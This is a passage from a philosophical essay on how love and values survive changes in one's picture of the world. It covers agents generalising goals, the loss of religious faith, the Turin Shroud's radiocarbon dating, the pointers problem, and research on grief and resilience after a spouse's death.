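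Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving their existing values. He also describes how values can become less general, as when someone who cares about friendship in general gradually comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who replied to the post, offered a simpler explanation. Agents model the world at several levels of detail. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob needs a broader version of that goal when it begins to reason about whole countries, so "I like Alice and Bob" becomes "I like people". Ideally, the broader goal remains a means, and the agent might work to improve the national economy only for the sake of Alice and Bob. Ruthenis thinks that people come to care about humanity for its own sake partly because they use the broad goal so often that they forget where it came from.

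If the agent forgot its detailed model, it could choose to save strangers over its friends. Suppose that Alice and Bob live in a town of 10,000 people, and the agent values the survival of each of them at 1 and that of everyone else at 0. Its abstract model records only how many residents survive a flood. If any group of n survivors is as likely as any other, the group will include 2n/10,000 of the agent's two friends on average, so the abstract model values each resident at 0.0002. A plan that saves Alice and Bob scores 0.0004 and a plan that saves any three strangers scores 0.0006, so the agent would save the strangers. Averaging also removed the cherished statue's special value, but this agent still knows exactly who Alice and Bob are and can avoid the mistake by checking the detailed model before it acts.

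Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect model of the world would keep the broader goal as a means. But he thought that abstract ideas change how real agents understand the details. For example, students who acquire strong political convictions may come to feel differently about friends who disagree. Ruthenis accepted that people were a messy example.

*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) suggests one reason for the mess. It argues that a human value is spread across much of a person's mind rather than contained in a single concept, plan or part of the brain. Someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the habits of being together have gone. If values are spread out in this way, a person could identify Alice correctly in a new ontology and still fail to carry over the friendship.

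Ruthenis then gave a simpler example, in which an agent wants one gear in a large machine to turn once a minute. Learning what the gear does for the machine, or what atoms it consists of, gives the agent no reason to change its goal. Ngo replied that the agent's idea of "the same gear" might change. The agent might discover that it had been thinking of the gear as whichever one drives the piston, and that it had been wrong about which gear that was. Ruthenis thought this was only a factual mistake, like having the wrong number for a friend's bank account. Once you learn the right number, you send the money there, and you still care about your friend as before.

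Ngo's best example was a gear that repairs itself, constantly losing atoms and gaining new ones. There may be no clear line between this gear and another one, but "the gear that drives the piston" is still clear and simple. An agent that wanted well-defined values might start to care about whatever drives the piston, and would then be content with a copy. This is functional recovery, but the agent adopts it because it is simpler, not because it had only ever valued the gear as a means. Ruthenis replied that such an agent would have to care more about simplicity than about the gear, and that having no values would be simplest.

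Ruthenis is right that abstraction alone doesn't turn love for Alice and Bob into love for people in general. But that argument assumes an accurate model of individuals, and Ruthenis treats cases where the model breaks down separately. Ngo is right that such a breakdown puts pressure on an agent to adopt a definition it can apply, but the simplest definition may not fit the agent's attachment. If the agent valued the gear because it had been in the machine since the first day, it could use a description based on gradual repair, which its model can record as well as it records the piston's movement. A spare gear in a drawer would not fit that description, even if it could drive the piston perfectly.

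## A god, a relic or a friend that was never there

In every case so far, the new ontology contained at least one thing that might be what the person had valued. Sometimes it contains no such thing. The valued thing may never have existed, as a woman who loses her faith concludes about God. It may exist but lack the history that people valued it for, as when a test shows that a relic is over a thousand years too young. Or it may have existed and be gone, like a husband who has died. Functional recovery still offers an answer in each case, because other things can serve the same purpose after the original is gone or has turned out to be unreal.

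### Three responses to the loss of God

Yudkowsky describes on Arbital three ways that people who believe goodness is whatever God wants (*divine command theory*) can respond when they stop believing in God. They can lament a gap in the universe that nothing will fill. They can look for whatever most resembles a god and base their morality on that. Or they can give up the theory, go back to the feelings they had before they adopted it, and attach those feelings to the world as they now understand it. Yudkowsky thinks that a person who is still confused might reasonably find the third response the most appealing and the first the least.

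That seems right for someone who needed a theory of morality, but not for Miriam, who prayed every morning for thirty years because she loved God. She would have agreed that God gave her guidance and a purpose, but she would have been offended by the suggestion that this was why she loved him.

Looking for a substitute doesn't help her much. The nearest thing to a god might be the universe, the moral law or, one day, a very intelligent machine that could give her advice and even answer her prayers. But Nadia had reason to refuse even an exact duplicate of Tom, and none of these things is close to a duplicate of God.

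Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to a case in which love survives. He imagines aliens who take orders from a Hive Queen and feel by instinct that she knows everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, they might decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or build a new queen who knows as much as possible. An alien who loved her queen could go on loving her, because the queen is still there and only a belief about her has changed, as with the light that turned out to be Venus. A newly built queen would be a stranger to the alien, even if she gave better orders.

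Going back to earlier feelings helps Miriam more. Before she knew any theology, she may have felt awe at the night sky, been grateful to be alive, and wished that somebody knew her completely. She can still feel awe, since the sky is still there. Gratitude is harder, because people are usually grateful *to* someone, so she may have to settle for being glad. Friends can partly satisfy her wish to be known. But her love for God grew later, out of prayers and stories, and it was for the God they were about.

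Yudkowsky's test of imagining that you had always known the facts has a similar result. If Miriam had grown up knowing that there was no God, she would never have loved him, so the test removes her love and doesn't give it a new object.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason not to go back too far. Some of the convictions people prize most grew out of beliefs he regards as false. He mentions that Christian theology seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who threw out everything she had learned from a mistaken theory might throw out such convictions too. Miriam began visiting the sick because she believed God loved them, but she has no reason to stop now, because over the years she came to care about them herself.

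Lamenting is the only one of the three responses about God himself rather than what Miriam got from him or felt before she knew of him. Yudkowsky calls it "wailing in horror", which makes it sound like something to get over. Lamenting him is also a strange kind of mourning, because nobody has died.

### The cake that nobody baked

According to the three-part claim about values, people's values aren't harmed when they learn that something they valued doesn't exist. In the online discussion, the claim's author defended it with the example of a boy walking home from school, looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake. She was too busy, so there is no cake. The boy is disappointed, but his values haven't changed, and he might even bake a cake himself. Likewise, a believer who loses her faith would still value God if God existed.

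This is a good argument that values can survive such discoveries, but it illustrates a fourth possibility outside the claim's three, in which the boy's value persists but goes unsatisfied. Nothing in the kitchen corresponds to the cake, he wasn't secretly after something else, and his liking for cake wasn't a rule of thumb.

Critics replied that the cake is a poor analogy for God, because the boy's other pleasures don't depend on the cake, whereas many believers think that God makes everything else good. One critic imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then learns that nothing in its universe can have experiences. The defender accepted that the universe would be worthless to the robot, but said that its values would still be the same. That is consistent, but the robot now gives every outcome a value of zero, so its values can't help it choose anything.

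Another critic said that someone who loses her faith is the same human being but a different agent. The critic argued that a committed believer can't imagine herself as an unbeliever and would not accept the later unbeliever as her heir. The defender answered that a religion may teach people to feel this way because the feeling keeps them in it, and that former believers may deny that the agent they used to be has died.

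Whether Miriam mourns seems to be better evidence of this than her own judgment before or after she lost her faith, because she isn't impartial at either time. A wholly new agent with Miriam's body and memories would have no more reason to miss God than to miss Zeus. If Miriam wakes at six and finds it painful that there is nobody to pray to, at least part of what she valued has survived.

A third participant thought that faith need not weaken. Mathematicians reason about infinite numbers that don't exist in the physical world, and a believer can keep addressing God in imagination, whereas the boy can't eat an imaginary cake. This may be a reason for Miriam to keep up her morning prayers, but she had wanted God to hear them. If Kreft is right that love involves wanting a conversation with an independent thinker, an imagined God can't give Miriam that, because he can only say what she imagines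 him saying.

### Ghosts and the pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, an online post about how an AI could learn what people value, raises the same issue with ghosts. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy. A model of the world represents these as *latent variables*. Suppose a man cares whether ghosts are happy, not just whether he believes they are. An AI that used his model of the world to help him would predict badly, because the model is wrong. But a better model might have no variable for the happiness of ghosts, so part of what he values would be undefined. The post concludes that people's values are defined within their own models and may make no sense outside them.

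One reader replied that there was no crisis. The reader wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, and can want this while believing that there are none. We could write the value of an outcome as the value of everything else the man cares about plus the total happiness of all ghosts. If there are no ghosts, their total happiness is zero whatever he does, so this part of his values is still well defined but makes no difference to his choices. No ghost is unhappy, so this part isn't unsatisfied in the way the boy's wish for cake is.

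Another participant then imagined a man who justifies almost everything he does as a way of making his ancestors happy. If he stops believing in ghosts, he could give up everything he had justified this way, keep it all without the justification, or keep it by understanding "making ancestors happy" more abstractly. He could also keep most of it and revise only what ancestor worship had distorted. These options make sense for values such as honesty or hard work, but they don't settle what he should do with his affection for his grandfather.

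Yet the man's grandfather was once alive, so there was someone to love. The man has discovered that his grandfather has been gone since the day he died, and he may now begin to grieve for someone he had thought of as out of sight. His situation is therefore closer to a widow's than to Miriam's.

Miriam's love may persist unsatisfied or may have lost its content, depending on whether anything could count as satisfying it. She may always have wanted there to be a creator who loves people. She can still describe a world with such a creator and regret that she doesn't live in it, so that wish is unsatisfied in the same way as the boy's. But her love was for a particular being. Kripke argued that since Sherlock Holmes is fictional, no possible person would have been Holmes. A detective might have lived in Baker Street and solved the same crimes, but nothing would have made him Holmes rather than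 someone who matched the description in the stories.

The same thing can happen with a friend. Suppose Owen has exchanged letters for ten years with a lighthouse keeper called Clara, and then learns that a clerk invented her. If he traces his affection back through the letters, he arrives at the clerk. Some of it might reasonably pass to the clerk, who did write the jokes. But Owen admired Clara for rowing out in a storm, and nobody did that. If he later meets a real lighthouse keeper who once rowed out in a storm and makes similar jokes, she can satisfy his wish for such a friend, but she isn't Clara. Nothing he could discover would count as finding Clara. On Kripke's view, then, his attachment to her has lost its content, and so has Miriam's love if the stories about God lead back to no one.

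Someone who thinks that we love whoever fits a certain description would disagree. On that view, God is whoever fits what Miriam believed, and Clara is whoever fits the letters, so both attachments still have content even though no one fits the descriptions. But then the real lighthouse keeper would be Clara if she fitted the letters well enough, which is hard to believe.

### The Turin Shroud

The Shroud of Turin is a linen cloth more than four metres long that bears the faint image of a man with the wounds of crucifixion. According to tradition, the followers of Jesus wrapped his body in it. Its documented history begins in France in the 1350s. In 1988 laboratories in Tucson, Oxford and Zurich used radiocarbon, which decays at a known rate once a plant has died, to date pieces cut from one corner. In 1989 Damon and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the linen dated from between 1260 and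 1390, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

Several researchers have since challenged this date. In 2005 the chemist Raymond Rogers argued that the corner came from a later repair. But about three-quarters of the sample would have to be sixteenth-century thread for a first-century cloth to produce the measured date. In 2019 Casabianca and colleagues analysed the laboratories' raw data and found that the results disagreed too much for the published range to be reliable. But the laboratories' averages were only about a century apart, and a first-century cloth would require an error of more than twelve centuries. In 2022 De Caro and colleagues used X-rays to measure how far a thread had aged, and reported that it could be about 2,000 years old. Their estimate depends on the temperature and humidity at which the cloth was kept, which nobody recorded for most of that time. A medieval date is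 still much more likely.

Despite its new date, the shroud is still in Turin, and its image can still lead visitors to think about the crucifixion. When Pope John Paul II visited in 1998, he left the question of its origin to scientists and called it a "mirror of the Gospel", which it can be whatever its age. So someone who valued the cloth for what it brings to mind has lost nothing. But a pilgrim who treasured it because she believed it had touched the body of Jesus has lost the basis for her attachment.

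She now has to decide whether she was attached to the cloth in Turin or to the burial cloth of Jesus, whichever cloth that was. Until now she had no reason to separate them. If she was attached to the burial cloth, it probably rotted long ago, and she has lost something that once existed. If she was attached to the cloth in Turin, she still has it, and she may find other things in its history to treasure. People have prayed before it for more than six centuries and saved it from a burning chapel in 1532. But this history would be a new reason to value the cloth, much as officials found a new reason to value the restored walls of Carcassonne.

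A pilgrim who isn't convinced by the radiocarbon date can reason like the museum staff who lost track of their Vermeer. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the legend is true, she still has some of her old reason to protect the cloth, and also a reason to want more tests.

### Moller on quick recovery from grief

Unlike Clara, a dead husband did exist, and unlike the shroud, he had the history for which his wife loved him. In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) finds it troubling that many people recover so quickly from such a loss. In one study he cites, nearly half of the bereaved spouses did not have even mild depression. In another, bereaved spouses differed from a control group in symptoms of depression only at two months after the death. About a tenth of bereaved people feel considerably better than they did before the death. In one study of remarriage, the median time to remarriage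 was 1.7 years for white widowers and 3.5 years for white widows. Moller acknowledges that some people never recover, and that the risk of dying rises sharply soon after a spouse's death.

Moller draws a conclusion about how important these people's spouses were to them. A baseball player is important to his team if the team struggles without him and nobody else could do his job, so we can learn how important he was by seeing what happens when he leaves. If a widow is soon as happy as before and marries again, her husband may have mattered a great deal as a companion and lover, but it seems that somebody else could play those roles. Moller writes that spouses are needed in ways that are "functional rather than idiosyncratic". He doesn't infer that these people never loved their spouses, since they made sacrifices for them and suffered when they suffered. People also adapt surprisingly well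 to severe spinal injuries, and nobody thinks they didn't care about being able to walk.

If Moller is right, bereaved people often practise functional recovery without choosing to. He accepts that no second marriage exactly copies the first, and he doesn't criticise anyone for remarrying. But he thinks the dead husband would have had reason to regret how little it mattered that he, rather than someone else, was the husband.

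Moller also thinks that people understand the value of things partly through their emotions, so a widow who has stopped feeling her loss no longer fully understands it. He imagines the *Super-resilient*, who would face great danger for their spouses but shrug when a spouse dies and then check what is on television. Most people find them disturbing, which suggests that there is something to regret about recovering quickly. The *Sub-resilient*, at the other extreme, feel a loss as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. Moller doesn't recommend their lives, but he thinks they understand something that other people lose. He adds that his argument would still apply if grief usually lasted a few years instead of a few months.

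### The evidence on bereavement

In *Resilience to loss and chronic grief*, one of the studies that Moller cites, Bonanno, Wortman, Lehman and colleagues (2002) followed 205 people from several years before their spouses died until 18 months afterwards. Having data from before the deaths was unusual, and it let them tell grief from depression that was already there. Resilience was the most common of the five patterns they found. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* (2020) gives figures from research of this kind: 66.3 per cent of people were resilient, 14.5 per cent had chronic depression, 10.1 per cent had been depressed and improved, and 9.1 per cent had chronic grief. Most of the resilient people still had passing distress or yearning, and *Time without you* (2025) describes widowhood as a time of intense suffering for most people.

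Later researchers disputed how common resilience is. Many earlier studies used a statistical method that sorts people into groups whose well-being follows similar curves over time. They assumed that people vary by a similar amount within every group, and that members of the same group all change in the same way. Infurna and Luthar (2016) dropped both assumptions in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*, and resilience went from the most common pattern to the least common.

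In *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016) replied that their critics had used different years and participants from the same German survey, and that the critics' new models sorted people less clearly. Those models also contained no group with lasting severe grief, which usually affects 10 to 15 per cent of bereaved people. The absence of this group is a strong reason to doubt the new models, though it doesn't show that the old assumptions were correct.

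The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss* (2017), Infurna and Luthar used a similar method and followed 421 Australians who lost a spouse.

| Measure | Share who were resilient |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 66% |
| General health, as they saw it | 37% |
| Physical functioning | 28% |
| Positive feelings | 26% |
| Negative feelings | 19% |
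| All five measures | 8% |

A fifth of them were not resilient on any measure. More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* (2024) cites reviews that classify about 66 per cent of people as resilient after major stressors of all kinds. *When the body speaks of loss* (2025) reports that between 3 and 10 per cent of bereaved adults have prolonged grief disorder, which is severe grief that lasts at least six months or a year, depending on the diagnostic manual. So Moller's claim that most people escape lasting devastation still looks sound, but his claim that they soon return to normal holds only on some measures.

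We can't tell from any of these measures whether someone has taken the dead person's place. In the Australian study, the strongest predictors of resilience were staying engaged in everyday activities and social relationships, followed by expecting comfort from others in times of distress. A widow can do all of this without putting anyone in her husband's place.

### Why coping is not replacement

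In *Grief and Recovery* (2017), Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder argue that Moller's comparison with a baseball team leaves out another way a person can be important. A team may care only about how well it plays, but people also care about what kind of people they are. A husband may have awakened his wife's love of modern dance or made her rethink convictions she had never questioned. When she recovers from his death, she does so as the person he helped her become, so her recovery doesn't show that he was unimportant.

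They accept, and aren't troubled, that a spouse may be *instrumentally replaceable*, meaning that somebody else could provide as much security and companionship. In a good marriage, as they describe it, a wife loves her husband's wry humour as it appears in him, though the same humour might put her off in another man. She also appreciates it without ranking it, as parents can be enchanted by their baby's smile though countless other babies smile just as well. If she later loves someone else in this way, she has formed a second attachment without necessarily transferring the first.

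We can test this by supposing that her first husband survived a shipwreck and comes home. If her second husband had inherited all of the first one's value, the first one's return would hardly matter to her. But it would surely matter a great deal to most remarried widows. They might be overjoyed and also in agony over what to do, because they would love two men and could be married to only one. Moller's evidence shows that someone else can fill a husband's role, but it doesn't show that the role was what the widow loved.

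Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks recovery is disturbing because the widow will no longer care for her husband, not because, as Moller holds, she will no longer see how much he mattered. This is a more serious worry because it is about the attachment itself rather than who can fill a role.

But a person can stop suffering without ceasing to care. If Tenen is right that valuing something for its own sake involves seeing reasons to protect it, a widow may still value her husband when she keeps his letters, corrects people who misremember him, and finishes the wall he was building, even if none of this makes her sad any more. Smuts's description would fit a widow who no longer saw any such reasons. Moller himself notes that some people who report little distress also report grieving for a long time. *From my life, she will never be gone* (2025), a case study of one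 bereaved person, takes its title from a remark expressing this kind of lasting bond.

### Whether grief is the accurate response

A widow can grieve without searching for anything. She may know exactly what has happened and accept that nothing can take her husband's place. Her grief then seems accurate, because he is irreplaceable. In terms of functional recovery, however, grief looks like an unfinished search that should end when the mourner finds something else to serve the same purpose.

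If grief is accurate for that reason, it is hard to see why it should ever end. A widow's husband is still dead and still just as irreplaceable after fifty years, so perhaps the Sub-resilient are right. Schönherr (2019), in *Love, Death, Grief*, distinguishes whether grief is still fitting from whether it is rational all things considered. The widow might therefore have good reason to stop grieving, for the sake of her health or her children, even if grief would still be fitting.

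The conflict may also be smaller than this suggests. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder point out that brief but intense sadness can give someone a deep and lasting understanding of what she has lost. She can keep that understanding without feeling sad every day, just as someone who was once badly frightened by a river can know it is dangerous without staying frightened. If so, a widow can still understand her loss accurately long after she has stopped suffering from it.

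Understanding the loss also means understanding the person. Gormley argues that mourners have an ethical task to see the lost person as someone with an independent reality. He finds C. S. Lewis struggling with this task in *A Grief Observed*, which Lewis wrote after his wife died. A widow might gradually turn her husband into a saint, and then come across an irritable letter he wrote that reminds her what he was like. She can use the letter to correct her picture of him because he existed independently of her memories.

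Owen can't do this for Clara, because there is nothing about her to get right beyond what the clerk wrote. Miriam is in a similar position if there was never a God. If either of them grieves as though someone had died, the grief is inaccurate. Still, Owen has lost ten years of trust and the letters he looked forward to. Miriam has lost a way of starting the day, the feeling that someone was listening, and perhaps a congregation. She can accurately grieve for these. She can also be disappointed that there is no God, as the boy is disappointed that there is no cake, though hers may last for the rest of her life.
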